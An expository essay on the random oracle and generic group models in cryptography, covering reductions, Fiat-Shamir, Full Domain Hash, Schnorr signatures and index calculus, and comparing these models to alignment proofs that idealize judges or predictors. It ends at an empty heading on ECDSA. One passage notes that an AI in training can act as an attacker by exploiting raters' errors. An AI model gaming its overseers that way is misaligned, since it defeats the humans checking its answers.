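# The random oracle model as a precedent for alignment proofs that assume ideal components

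## What it means to prove a system safe with an ideal component

The random oracle model is a setting for security proofs in cryptography. Everyone, including the attacker, can query the same public function, called the random oracle, which returns a uniformly random answer to each new input and the same answer whenever that input is repeated. No such function exists in software, so after a cryptographer proves a protocol secure with the random oracle, an engineer replaces the oracle with an ordinary hash function, such as SHA-256, to run the protocol. Many signature and encryption schemes in daily use have only this kind of security proof.

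An ideal component is a part of a system that a proof replaces with a perfect mathematical object that can only be queried. The random oracle is one example. Cryptographers have disputed the value of such proofs since 1998, when Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. The dispute now also matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because alignment researchers prove theorems of the same form about ideal judges and ideal predictors, which engineers can only approximate.

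### Hash functions

A hash function maps a message of any length to a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, for example, is a public procedure that anyone can run to turn a password or a whole film into 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US standards institute, lists what users may expect of an approved function. Given a random digest, nobody can feasibly find a message that hashes to it (preimage resistance, or one-wayness). Given a message, nobody can feasibly find a second one with the same digest. Nor can anyone feasibly find any two messages that share a digest (collision resistance), though such pairs must exist because there are more messages than digests.

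Cryptographers measure these strengths in bits, where a strength of *b* bits means that the best attack takes about 2ᵇ steps. NIST gives SHA-256 a strength of 256 bits for preimages and 128 for collisions. The collision figure is lower because any two messages can collide. There are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs among 2¹²⁸ digests, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a collision becomes likely after about 2¹²⁸ digests. Both figures hold only if nobody finds a flaw in the design. The older SHA-1, with its 160-bit digests, should have 80 bits of strength against collisions, but it has less, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

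Protocol designers rely on hash functions for more than collision resistance. A common way to sign a message *m* is to publish f⁻¹(H(*m*)), where H is the hash function and f is a trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can invert. If f is RSA, the best-known such function, the product of two signatures is a valid signature on any third message whose hash equals the product of the first two hashes. Collision resistance does not stop a forger from finding three such messages. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, listed other properties that people expected of MD5, a popular hash function of the time, on short inputs. For instance, people expected that nobody could find an input equal to its own digest, or one whose 128-bit digest contained more than 120 ones. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no formal definition that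 covered a large share of these expectations, and were not sure that anyone could find one.

### Attackers, games and reductions

A security proof has to define the attacker, which cryptographers take to be any efficient program. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, a number (roughly the key length) that the designer can raise. Cryptographers then define security in terms of a game. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004), a tutorial on such proofs, describes the game as an exchange of messages between two programs, an attacker and a "challenger", that continues until the attacker has won or lost.

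In the game for public-key encryption, the challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker picks two messages. The challenger flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its winning probability and one half. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in the security parameter.

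Nobody can list every efficient program, so the proof uses a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of a problem believed hard. Shoup works through an example with ElGamal encryption. The scheme uses a group, in this case a finite set with a multiplication in which every element is a power of one element g. The secret key is a random number x and the public key is gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random y and sends gʸ together with gˣʸ·m. The receiver, who has x, computes gˣʸ from gʸ and divides by it to recover m. The hard problem is to tell a "real" triple (gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ) from a "random" triple (gˣ, gʸ, gᶻ), where z is chosen independently of x and y. The assumption that no efficient program can do this is called the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption.

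Suppose an attacker wins the ElGamal game 60 per cent of the time. We can use it to test whether a triple (A, B, C) is real or random. We play the challenger and give the attacker A as the public key. When it sends two messages, we choose one by coin flip, call it m, and return B and C·m. If the triple is real, this is exactly the ElGamal game, so the attacker guesses right 60 per cent of the time. If the triple is random, C is a random element that hides m completely, so any attacker guesses right half the time. We answer "real" whenever the attacker guesses right. We are then ten percentage points more likely to answer "real" for a real triple than for a random one, which contradicts the assumption.

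The reduction uses only the attacker's inputs and outputs, so it applies to every attacker. It shows that if decisional Diffie-Hellman holds in the group, no efficient program wins the game. The keys, group and ciphertexts in the game are the ones the real scheme uses, and the proof replaces none of them with an ideal version. Cryptographers say a proof is in the standard model when it assumes only that stated computational problems are hard.

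### The method of Bellare and Rogaway

Schemes with standard-model proofs in the early 1990s tended to be slow. One that Bellare and Rogaway describe applies f separately to encrypt each bit, so a 1,000-bit message under a 2,048-bit key becomes about two million bits. Their alternative picks a random r and sends f(r) along with the exclusive-or of the message and G(r), where G is a random oracle. (Exclusive-or flips each message bit where the matching bit of G(r) is a one.) For the same message and key, this produces about 3,000 bits and applies f once.

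The method behind the scheme has four steps. The designer defines the security goal in a world where all parties share a random oracle, devises an efficient protocol in that world, proves that the protocol meets the definition, and then replaces every call to the oracle with a computation of a concrete hash function h. The first three steps produce a theorem, and the last, called instantiation, produces the protocol people use. In *From Identification to Signatures via the Fiat-Shamir Transform*, Abdalla, An and colleagues make sense of a random choice among infinitely many functions by treating the oracle as a table that starts empty. The oracle looks up each query in the table and, if there is no entry, draws a random answer and records it.

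Bellare and Rogaway called the last step, replacing the random oracle with a concrete function h, heuristic. They insisted that all claims of provable security held only inside the random oracle model, and wrote that the success of the replacement was something "we trust from experience". They also pointed out that no concrete h truly resembles a random function, since a short program is enough to specify it. They required the problem and the protocol to be "independent" of h, because it is easy to write an unnatural protocol that refers explicitly to a given h, is secure with a random oracle, and fails when h replaces the oracle. The weakest point in the method as they stated it is that they did not formally define "independence", so a user has no test for whether a protocol satisfies the condition.

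They defended the method by comparing it with the practice of the time, which was mostly to propose a protocol, wait for an attack and fix the flaw. A result of the form "this protocol is secure to the extent that h instantiates a random oracle" seemed to them a large improvement, even though nobody could define that extent.

### The Fiat-Shamir transform

The model's most important single use is older than the 1993 paper. Fiat and Shamir, in *How To Prove Yourself*, a paper for the CRYPTO '86 conference, began with a protocol by which a smart card proves its identity without giving away its secret. In the smallest version, n is the product of two large secret primes, the card's secret is a number s, and its public key is v = 1/s², with all arithmetic modulo n. The prover (the card) and the verifier exchange three messages:

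1. Commitment: the prover picks a random r and sends z = r².
2. Challenge: the verifier sends a random bit e.
3. Response: the prover sends y = r if e is 0, and y = r·s if e is 1. The verifier accepts if y²·vᵉ equals z.

A cheating prover that doesn't know s can prepare for only one value of e. If it expects 0, it sends r² and later answers r. If it expects 1, it sends r²·v and again answers r. It cannot prepare for both, because two valid answers y₀ and y₁ to the same commitment would give (y₀/y₁)² = v, a square root of v, and finding such roots is as hard as factoring n. So it passes each one-bit challenge with probability one half, and twenty in a row with probability about one in a million. The verifier's challenge carries no information, but the protocol is secure only if the prover commits before seeing it.

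The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the verifier. To sign a message M, the signer computes a commitment as before, uses the hash of the commitment and M as the challenge, computes the response, and publishes the commitment and response as the signature. Anyone can recompute the hash and run the verifier's check. The same idea works for longer protocols if the verifier only sends random values. Each challenge then becomes a hash of the conversation so far. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for internet use, defines the transform in this general form and also models the hash function as a random oracle.

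A random oracle makes it fairly clear why this should work. The signer must fix the commitment before learning the challenge, because the oracle's answer does not exist until someone queries it. However, a forger can now try commitments in private until it gets a challenge it can answer, so Fiat and Shamir raised the total length of the challenge from 20 bits to at least 72. Abdalla and colleagues later found the exact condition for security. In their game, the forger can query the oracle and request signatures on messages of its choice, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. Provided the prover draws its commitments from a large enough space, the signature scheme is secure in the random oracle model if and only if an eavesdropper on the original three-message protocol cannot impersonate the prover.

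The hash must also cover the statement being proved, including the public key. Orrù (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, an earlier version of the draft, gives the example of a protocol for showing that two public values X and Y contain the same secret exponent. If the implementer leaves X and Y out of the hash, a cheating prover can choose the other values at random, compute the challenge, and then solve for an X and a Y that pass the check. The verifier then accepts a false statement. This attack would also work with a true random oracle, so it shows a flaw in the implementation and doesn't help settle whether it is safe to assume an ideal component.

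A generic attack uses a component only through its inputs and outputs, so it also works against the ideal version. Fiat and Shamir proved their signature scheme secure for a truly random function and concluded that no generic attack could break it unless factoring was easy. They allowed that a specialized attack on a particular function might exist, but held that it would only show that function to be "demonstrably non-random". Much of the later dispute is over whether the function is at fault in such a case.

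### What a proof can rest on

The proofs above lean on supports of different kinds, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

A hardness assumption is a claim about real mathematical objects, such as "no efficient program factors these numbers". It is either true or false, but nobody has proved it, and a good enough algorithm would refute it. This does happen. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses had always been there. Such a discovery leaves a reduction logically valid, and engineers can switch to a problem that still looks hard. The newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

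An ideal component is different, because everyone knows from the start that the real part does not match it. Writing down a typical function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs takes 256 × 2²⁵⁶ bits, while the code for SHA-256 fits on a page or two. The statement "SHA-256 is a random oracle" is therefore false, and the open question is whether that does any harm in a particular protocol. Sometimes a designer can replace the ideal component with an assumption. If the attacker has no direct access to the oracle, a pseudorandom function (a function with a secret key, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random ones) can usually take its place, and the proof then holds in the standard model. This fails with a public hash function, because it has no secret key. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no complexity assumption that captured the useful properties of a public random oracle, and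 listed the search for one as future work.

A proof may also simplify the setting by leaving out of the game something that real attackers can do, and it can then miss an attack even if the component in the proof is entirely real. The encryption game above, for example, never lets the attacker see a decryption. In the fast scheme of Bellare and Rogaway, flipping a bit in the second half of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who can get altered ciphertexts decrypted can recover the original message. Bellare and Rogaway enlarged the game to include a decryption service and added a hash of r and the message to the ciphertext, which let them prove the stronger property. Other omissions are left to engineers. The identification protocol assumes a fresh r each time. If a card's faulty random number generator repeats r, and the card answers r once and r·s the next time,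 anyone who sees both answers can divide them to find s.

Some alignment proofs have the same outline as a random oracle proof. In work on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, a theorem may treat the judge as an oracle that reliably decides the questions put to it. Other theorems concern an agent built around a predictor that performs perfect Bayesian inference, weighing every hypothesis it considers exactly as probability theory prescribes. A developer who applies such a theorem then hires human raters as the judge or trains a neural network as the predictor, which corresponds to Bellare and Rogaway's fourth step, replacing the oracle with a real hash function. The assumption that the raters always judge correctly is much more like "SHA-256 is a random oracle" than "factoring is hard", because nobody believes it. The developer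 therefore has to ask whether the raters' errors matter in this particular system. The AI system in training may be the attacker if the training rewards answers that the raters wrongly approve.

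## How a random oracle proof works, and which powers it uses

A short proof about the signature f⁻¹(H(*m*)), with RSA as f, shows how the method works. The signer multiplies two large secret primes to get a modulus N and publishes N with an exponent e. The function f raises a number to the power e modulo N. A secret exponent d reverses f, so that (xᵉ)ᵈ = x. The signature on *m* is H(*m*)ᵈ, and anyone can check a signature x by comparing xᵉ with H(*m*). The proof assumes that nobody without d can feasibly invert f on a random number y.

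Cryptographers call the scheme Full Domain Hash, because H has to spread messages over all the numbers that f accepts. Standards of the 1990s used only part of that range. In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, Bellare and Rogaway (1996) discuss one that fills most of the number with fixed bytes and puts a 128-bit MD5 digest at the end. They knew of no attack on it. But the padded digests are at most 2¹²⁸ numbers of a very regular form, and the assumption about random y doesn't cover them, even if MD5 is ideal.

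### The reduction

Suppose that a forger, given N and e, makes *h* hash queries and *s* signing requests and then forges a signature on a new message with probability ε. The reduction runs this forger inside a second program, the inverter, which receives N, e and a random y and has to compute yᵈ without knowing d. The inverter answers all the forger's queries itself:

1. Before it starts, it picks a random position j between 1 and q, where q = *h* + *s*.
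2. When the forger asks for the hash of its i-th new message, the inverter picks a random r, answers rᵉ, and records the message and r in a table. The j-th message is the exception, and there it answers y.
3. When the forger requests a signature, the inverter looks up the message and returns the recorded r. (If the forger has not yet hashed the message, the inverter makes that query first.) If the request is for the j-th message, the inverter gives up.
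4. When the forger outputs a message and a signature x, the inverter outputs x.

The signatures in step 3 are valid because the inverter chose each signature first and computed the hash from it. With toy values N = 33 and e = 3, it might pick r = 5, compute 5³ mod 33 = 26, return 26 as the hash, and later give 5 as the signature. A real signer starts from 26 and needs d to recover 5.

Until the inverter gives up, the forger cannot tell that anything is unusual, because every answer has the same distribution as a random oracle's. RSA permutes the numbers it acts on, so a random r gives a random rᵉ, and y is random too. Cryptographers use the term lazy sampling for drawing each answer only when the query arrives. It lets the inverter decide how to produce each entry of the table, as long as the entries look random.

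If the forger never hashed the message it signs, that message's hash has not been drawn yet, and x matches it with negligible probability. So the forged message is almost certainly one of the q messages in the table. The forger has no information about j, so its message is the j-th with probability 1/q. In that case the forger never requested a signature on it, the inverter never gave up, and xᵉ = y, so x is the inverse the inverter needed. The inverter therefore succeeds with probability about ε/q. If no efficient program inverts RSA with more than negligible probability, ε must be negligible.

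### How much security the proof loses

"Negligible" describes how ε shrinks as keys grow, but an engineer has to choose one key length. Bellare and Rogaway therefore restated the result in exact terms in 1996. If no program with about the forger's running time inverts RSA with probability above ε′, then no forger that computes *h* hashes and sees *s* signatures succeeds with probability above (*h* + *s*)·ε′. They considered a forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and sees 2³⁰ signatures, and supposed that ε′ is 2⁻⁶¹. The bound on forgery is then about one half, which is too high to be useful.

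*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) reduced the loss by planting the challenge in many answers. The inverter draws a fresh r for each hash query and answers rᵉ with probability p, and y·rᵉ otherwise. If the answer was rᵉ, it can sign the message by returning r. If the answer was y·rᵉ, it cannot sign, but a forged signature on that message equals yᵈ·r, and dividing by r gives yᵈ. The inverter succeeds if all *s* signing requests fall on messages it can sign and the forgery falls on one it cannot. The probability of this is at least pˢ·(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1 − 1/(*s* + 1), where it is about 1/(2.72·*s*).

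The forgery bound becomes 2.72·*s*·ε′. In the same example, with the same scheme and keys, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of one half. The bound no longer depends on the number of hash queries. This helps because only the attacker's computing power limits that number, while a signer can refuse to sign more than 2³⁰ messages.

Bellare and Rogaway had changed the scheme instead. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS), the signer hashes each message together with a fresh random seed. The inverter can then plant the challenge in its answer to every hash query the forger makes, and prepare its own signatures under seeds the forger is unlikely to have tried. With long enough seeds and digests, the forgery bound is almost ε′. They estimated in 1996 that Full Domain Hash needed a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee PSS gave with 1,024 bits, and RSA slows down quickly as the modulus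 grows.

Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses almost nothing. A loose reduction does not imply that an attack exists, and a better proof may remove the loss. Coron later published a proof that any reduction for Full Domain Hash must lose a factor of about *s*, but Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a flaw in it. Coron's result holds only for "certified" permutations, where anyone can check from the public key that f is a permutation, and RSA as used in practice is not certified.

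### Unpredictability, observability and programmability

The inverter relied on three properties of the oracle. The oracle's outputs are unpredictable, so a forger can get H(*m*) only by querying it. The inverter also saw every query, a power that cryptographers call observability, and chose the answers, which they call programmability. Planting y in an answer and computing a hash from a signature picked beforehand are both examples of programming.

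Encryption proofs rely more on observability. In the fast scheme of Bellare and Rogaway, which masks the message with G(r), an attacker that never queries G at r has no information about the message. The reduction therefore puts its challenge y in place of f(r) in the ciphertext, answers queries to G with random strings, and checks whether f maps each query to y. An attacker with a real advantage must eventually query G at the inverse of y. In their stronger scheme, which adds a hash of r and the message, the reduction also decrypts without the secret key by searching the attacker's past queries for an r and a message that fit the ciphertext. If it finds none, it rejects the ciphertext.

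SHA-256 provides neither programmability nor observability. Its standard fixes every output before the attack begins, so nobody can set the hash of a chosen message to y. The attacker computes the hash on their own computer, where nobody else sees the inputs. Unpredictability is only a conjecture for SHA-256, because its code is public and an attacker may study it for a shortcut that reveals something about H(*m*) without a full evaluation.

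The inverter fails at step 2 against a forger that has SHA-256 built in, because the forger computes its own hashes and the inverter has no r for any of them. The proof therefore rules out only generic attacks. A short note, *The Random Oracle Model*, suggests reading the model this way, as an assumption about the attacker rather than about the hash function.

### Proofs without programming

In the non-programmable random oracle model, the oracle is external to both the attacker and the reduction. The reduction still sees the attacker's queries but cannot influence the answers. *Random Oracles With(out) Programmability* (Fischlin, Lehmann and colleagues) points out that such a reduction, unlike one that chooses the oracle's answers, can still run when SHA-256 replaces the oracle. It would still need to see which inputs the attacker hashes. The paper also defines an intermediate setting in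 which the reduction can replace an answer with another random value, but not with a value of its choice.

Fischlin and colleagues showed that Full Domain Hash has no black-box reduction, meaning one that uses the forger only through its inputs and outputs, even in the intermediate setting. They did not find an attack on the scheme. Shoup's key-transport scheme sends f(r) and uses H(r) as the shared key. Its reduction has to answer decryption requests without knowing r, so it returns a random key and must give that same key if the attacker later queries H at r. This only requires setting H(r) to a random value, so the scheme has a proof in the intermediate setting, though it has no black-box proof when programming is banned altogether. The proof for OAEP, a widely used way of padding messages for RSA encryption, needs no programming.

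The results for the signature scheme and the key-transport scheme reverse under another restriction. *Non-adaptive programmability of random oracle* studies reductions that must decide on their changes to the oracle in advance, but can extract some auxiliary information from it during the attack. The paper gives a proof for RSA Full Domain Hash in this setting and rules out a black-box proof for Shoup's scheme. The two schemes therefore can't be ranked on a single scale by how much programming they need.

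Programming the oracle can also make possible a task that no real hash function allows. Nielsen (2001), in *Non-Committing Encryption is Too Easy in the Random Oracle Model*, considered encryption where a simulator must produce a ciphertext and later explain it as an encryption of any given message. With a programmable oracle, the simulator can send f(r) and a random string, then later set G(r) to whatever turns that string into the required message. Nielsen proved that the scheme loses this property under every instantiation of the oracle. Here programmability is part of what the scheme is supposed to achieve, whereas in Full Domain Hash only the proof uses it.

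### Proofs without observation

Ananth and Bhaskar (2012) removed the other power in *Non Observability in the Random Oracle Model*. In their non-observable model, the reduction may program the oracle but does not see the attacker's queries. They proved that a salted version of RSA Full Domain Hash stays secure in this model, as do Schnorr signatures, a compact scheme built with the Fiat-Shamir transform. The inverter described above keeps a table of queries, but it doesn't need one. It can instead fix a secret rule that assigns an r to every possible message and determines where to plant y, then recompute r from the rule when it signs a message.

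Other proofs depend on observing the hash queries. Some non-interactive proofs of knowledge have an "online extractor", a program that recovers the prover's secret from the list of hash queries the prover made. Ananth and Bhaskar showed that the best-known extractors of this kind, due to Fischlin, cannot exist without the ability to observe queries.

A designer can sometimes replace the power to set the oracle's answers with the power to read its queries. *Signatures from Sequential-OR Proofs*, by Fischlin, Harasser and Janson, studies a scheme with two public keys, where the signer knows the secret for only one. The signer makes a commitment for the known key and hashes it to get the challenge for the other key. Because it knows that challenge in advance, it can fake a matching commitment and response. It then hashes the faked commitment to get the challenge for the known key, and answers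 honestly. In the proof, the reduction signs with the one secret it holds, and must decide whether the other public key is genuine or a fake that has no secret. A forger that started with a fake key could not answer the challenge that comes back, so if the forger's first hash query concerns the doubtful key, that key must be genuine. The reduction can tell this from the order of the queries, without changing any answers.

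### Attackers with precomputed facts

Lazy sampling assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the oracle when the game starts. Real hash functions are public for years before an attack, so attackers can prepare. For example, people crack weak passwords with rainbow tables, which store precomputed hash values. The auxiliary-input random oracle model, which Unruh introduced in 2007, accounts for this preparation by giving the attacker B bits of advice before it makes Q queries. The advice can be any function of the entire oracle, however hard to compute.

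The advice makes some familiar guarantees false. A random oracle is collision resistant in the ordinary model, but the advice can contain two colliding messages. *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, by Dodis, Jain and colleagues, also cites Hellman's classic result that a program of size about 2^(2n/3), most of it precomputed, can invert a random function from n bits to n bits with constant probability. For n = 60, the program's size is about 2⁴⁰, whereas an attacker in the ordinary model needs about 2⁶⁰ queries.

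Proofs become harder because a freshly drawn answer may contradict the advice, and the attacker can notice. Unruh fixed the oracle at P points, chosen to fit the advice, and sampled lazily everywhere else. The attacker can detect this with probability at most about B·Q/P, and in general no better bound is possible. P therefore has to be enormous, which makes a reduction that carries the list of fixed points very inefficient. Dodis and colleagues instead answer queries with a pseudorandom function and compute the advice from that function, so advice and answers always agree. The simulation needs little more computation than the attacker itself. They combined this simulation with Unruh's method to prove that salting, which adds a random public string to each hash input, defeats precomputation in general.

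### Quantum queries

An attacker with a quantum computer can run SHA-256 on a superposition, a quantum state that combines many inputs. The quantum random oracle model, which security proofs for the newer post-quantum standards use, lets the attacker query the oracle the same way. A single query can then involve every possible message, so "the j-th message" no longer refers to a particular message. The inverter also cannot record the query in a table, because reading a superposition generally disturbs it.

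Full Domain Hash still has a proof that needs no observation, which Alamati, Maram and Masny adapt from one by Zhandry in *Non-Observable Quantum Random Oracle Model*. The inverter plants y at a random fraction λ of all inputs before the attack starts. A forger that makes q queries notices with probability at most (8/3)·q⁴·λ², while its forgery falls on a planted input with probability λ. Since λ² shrinks faster than λ, a small enough λ leaves the inverter some chance of success. Leaving signing requests aside, the best choice of λ gives the inverter a success probability of roughly ε²/(11·q⁴), compared with ε/(2.72·*s*) in Coron's proof. For 2⁶⁰ queries, this probability is far too small to guide the choice of key length, although the proof does establish security as keys grow.

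Reprogramming the oracle during an attack is harder when the attacker can make quantum queries. An attacker who makes q classical queries finds a change at one random n-bit input with probability at most q/2ⁿ. For q quantum queries, Alamati and colleagues use a bound of about 4q/2^(n/2). That bound assumes the point is chosen independently of the attacker, but many proofs need to change points that depend on what the attacker has done. In *Nonadaptive One-Way to Hiding Implies Adaptive Quantum Reprogramming*, Jaeger (2025) derives results for this adaptive case from results for points fixed in advance.

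The basic doubt about random oracles remains in weaker models. Alamati and colleagues note that the 1998 counterexamples do not depend on observing queries, so they still apply when a model drops observability.

### What Schnorr signatures lose

Schnorr's scheme works in a group generated by an element g. The secret key is a number a and the public key is gᵃ. To sign *m*, the signer picks a random k, computes R = gᵏ and the challenge c = H(R, *m*), and publishes c with z = k + a·c. The standard proof runs the forger once, rewinds it to the moment it queried H at (R, *m*), and programs the oracle to give a different answer c′. If the forger succeeds again with the same R, the two signatures satisfy z − z′ = a·(c − c′), and dividing by c − c′ gives a. The proof loses a factor of about the number of the forger's hash queries, because the second forgery may use a different query.

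*Schnorr Signatures are Tightly Secure in the ROM under a Non-interactive Assumption* (Cho, Fuchsbauer and O'Neill) avoids the loss while keeping the ordinary random oracle model, but it needs a new hardness assumption. It assumes that a variant of the discrete logarithm problem (finding a from gᵃ) is hard, and this variant depends on how the group represents its elements.

Security is harder to prove without programming the oracle. Fischlin and Fleischhacker (2013), in *Limitations of the Meta-reduction Technique*, showed that, under a somewhat stronger assumption about discrete logarithms, no reduction from discrete logarithms can work if it runs a single copy of the forger without programming the oracle, even if it rewinds the forger. Fleischhacker, Jager and Schröder (2019), in *On Tight Security Proofs for Schnorr Signatures*, found that no non-programming reduction that works in every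 group, however loose, can base Schnorr's scheme on a natural non-interactive group problem.

In *Schnorr-like Signatures in the Non-Observable Random Oracle Model*, Dietz and Hofheinz (2026) define a family of signature schemes with a verification step similar to Schnorr's, and study reductions that can neither program the random oracle nor observe the attacker's queries to it. Without those powers, no scheme in the family has a tight reduction to any group assumption that holds against attackers who use only the group's operations. Some schemes have loose reductions, which give a weaker guarantee for a given group size. Tight reductions are possible again in a slightly wider family. Existing variants with tighter proofs in more realistic models give up some of the compactness and speed that make Schnorr signatures attractive.

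## Generic groups: proofs against attackers who ignore how the group is written

A proof can idealize the group in Schnorr's scheme as well as the hash function. In the generic group model, an attacker can use a group only by asking an oracle to perform its operations. Such an attacker is called generic.

Schnorr's group, like ElGamal's, is cyclic, which means every element is a power of a generator, g. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. This group therefore has 11 elements, and exponents add modulo 11. The discrete logarithm of 13 is 7, because 2⁷ = 13 in this group.

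All cyclic groups with 11 elements have the same multiplication table, apart from the names of the elements. One is the integers modulo 11 under addition, with 1 as the generator. In that group the "x-th power" of 1 is x itself, so finding x is trivial. Whether discrete logarithms are hard to find therefore depends on how the elements are written.

### Random labels and Shoup's bound

Shoup (1997), in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, studied attackers who get no help from the way group elements are written. For a group with a prime number p of elements, the model labels each exponent from 0 to p − 1 with its own random bit string. The attacker receives the labels of 1 and x, which stand for the generator g and gˣ. It can submit any two labels it has and receive the label of the sum or difference of their exponents, and it wins if it outputs x. Its running time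 counts only these queries, however much other computation it does, so Shoup's lower bound on running time needs no hardness assumption.

The proof uses lazy sampling again, this time to postpone the choice of x:

1. The oracle stores an expression a·X + b for each label, where X stands for the unknown x. The first two expressions are 1 and X.
2. When the attacker asks for a sum or difference, the oracle adds or subtracts the two expressions. If the result is already on the list, it returns the old label. Otherwise it draws a new one.
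3. After the attacker has named its answer, the oracle draws x at random.

These replies differ from those of a real oracle only if two different expressions on the list have the same value at x, because a real oracle would have given them the same label. Two different expressions agree for at most one value of x, so any given pair collides with probability at most 1/p. After m queries the list has at most m + 2 expressions, which form at most (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs. If no pair collides, the labels contain no information about x, and the attacker's answer is right with probability 1/p. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore at most ((m + 2)(m + 1)/2 + 1)/p, which is of order m²/p.

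A generic attacker wins by finding a collision. If the attacker in the 11-element group sees that g³ˣ and g⁵ have the same label, then 3x = 5 modulo 11, so x = 9.

For p near 2²⁵⁶, an attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ queries succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁹⁷. The bound reaches one half at about 2¹²⁸ queries. A machine performing a billion billion group operations per second would need about ten trillion years to make that many queries.

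Known algorithms match the bound up to a small factor. The simplest, baby-step giant-step, picks a number s just above √p and stores the labels of g⁰, g¹, …, gˢ⁻¹ in a sorted table. It then divides gˣ by gˢ repeatedly until the result appears in the table. If this takes k divisions and the match is gⁱ, then x = k·s + i. The search takes about 2√p operations and uses the labels only to recognise repeats. If the number of elements in the group is composite, the Pohlig-Hellman algorithm, also generic, takes time that depends mainly on the square root of that number's largest prime factor, which is why designers prefer groups of prime order. The bound applies only to classical queries, since Shor's quantum algorithm finds discrete logarithms quickly in any group.

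Shoup proved bounds of the same order for other problems, including the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, on which the security of ElGamal encryption depends. Cryptographers who propose a new assumption about groups now often add a proof of this kind. Zhandry notes in *To Label, or Not To Label (in Generic Groups)* that such a proof at least shows that the assumption has no obvious flaw.

### Index calculus

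The best-known way to beat the bound is index calculus, which works in groups of integers modulo a prime. It relies on the fact that the elements are written as integers, and that integers can be factored:

1. Choose a set of small primes, called the factor base.
2. Compute gʳ for random r and try to factor the result, as an ordinary integer, over the factor base. Each success gives a linear equation between r and the discrete logarithms of the small primes.
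3. Collect enough equations to solve for those logarithms.
4. Multiply the target gˣ by random powers of g until the product factors over the base, then read off x.

Suppose the group is the powers of 2 modulo 23, and the factor base is 2 and 3. The logarithm of 2 is 1. Since 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 = 3² modulo 23, twice the logarithm of 3 is 5 modulo 11, so the logarithm of 3 is 8. To find x, the logarithm of 13, an attacker multiplies 13 by 2, which gives 26, or 3 modulo 23. Then x + 1 = 8, so x = 7. This method would fail if the group's elements were labelled with random strings, because the factors of a random label have no meaning in the group.

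For a prime q, basic index calculus takes time about exp(c√(log q · log log q)), where c is a constant. Doubling the length of q squares a generic attacker's work, which doubles the exponent, but it multiplies the exponent for index calculus by only about 1.5. More advanced versions, such as the number field sieve, are faster still. An engineer who used Shoup's bound to choose the size of q would therefore make q far too small, even though the bound is a correct theorem.

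Elliptic curves are the usual alternative. Their elements are points (x, y) that satisfy a cubic equation, and nobody has published a useful way to break a typical point into "small" points. According to Zhandry, essentially all known attacks on these groups are generic or use a pairing, a map from some curves into a finite field, where index calculus works. The exceptions target schemes that cryptographers deliberately designed to be insecure in every real group, as Dent first did in 2002.

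### The Jacobi symbol

RSA and related schemes work with integers modulo n, the product of two secret primes. These integers can be added as well as multiplied, so cryptographers extended the model to rings. A generic ring algorithm can add, subtract, multiply, divide and test for equality modulo n, but has no access to the integers. Aggarwal and Maurer proved in 2009 that breaking RSA with such algorithms is as hard as factoring n. Many readers took results of this kind as support for the conjecture that the same is true of ordinary algorithms.

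Jager and Schwenk (2012), in *On the Analysis of Cryptographic Assumptions in the Generic Ring Model*, tested that inference on the Jacobi symbol. The Jacobi symbol of a number modulo n is a product of signs, one for each prime factor of n. The sign is +1 if the number has a square root modulo that prime and −1 if it does not. For example, 2 has no square root modulo 3 or modulo 5, so its symbol modulo 15 is (−1)(−1) = +1. A fast, well-known algorithm computes the symbol without factoring n. Some of its steps divide one integer by another and keep the remainder, which is not an operation of the ring.

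Jager and Schwenk proved that a generic ring algorithm cannot compute the Jacobi symbol efficiently unless factoring is easy. A number modulo n corresponds to a pair of remainders, one for each of n's two secret prime factors, and every ring operation acts on the two remainders separately. A generic algorithm can get information about its input only by computing an expression that is zero for some inputs and nonzero for others. Two inputs, one of each kind, can be combined by pairing the first remainder of one with the second remainder of the other. For at least one of the two combinations, the expression is zero modulo one prime and nonzero modulo the other, so its greatest common divisor with n is one of the secret primes. A random number has a good enough chance of being such a combination that any successful generic algorithm could be used to factor n.

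The same theorem covers the quadratic residuosity problem, which is to decide whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo n. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard. The result in the generic ring model is therefore the same for an easy problem and a closely related one that seems hard, which makes it weak evidence about either. In the conference version, Jager and Schwenk (2009) concluded that the model "cannot give any evidence" of hardness. In the journal version, they say only that a proof in the model is not a very strong indicator, and that it still rules out every algorithm that ignores the representation. The later wording seems logically right to me, but such a proof does not rule out many of the algorithms people actually use for integers modulo n.

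### A security property that ECDSA lacks

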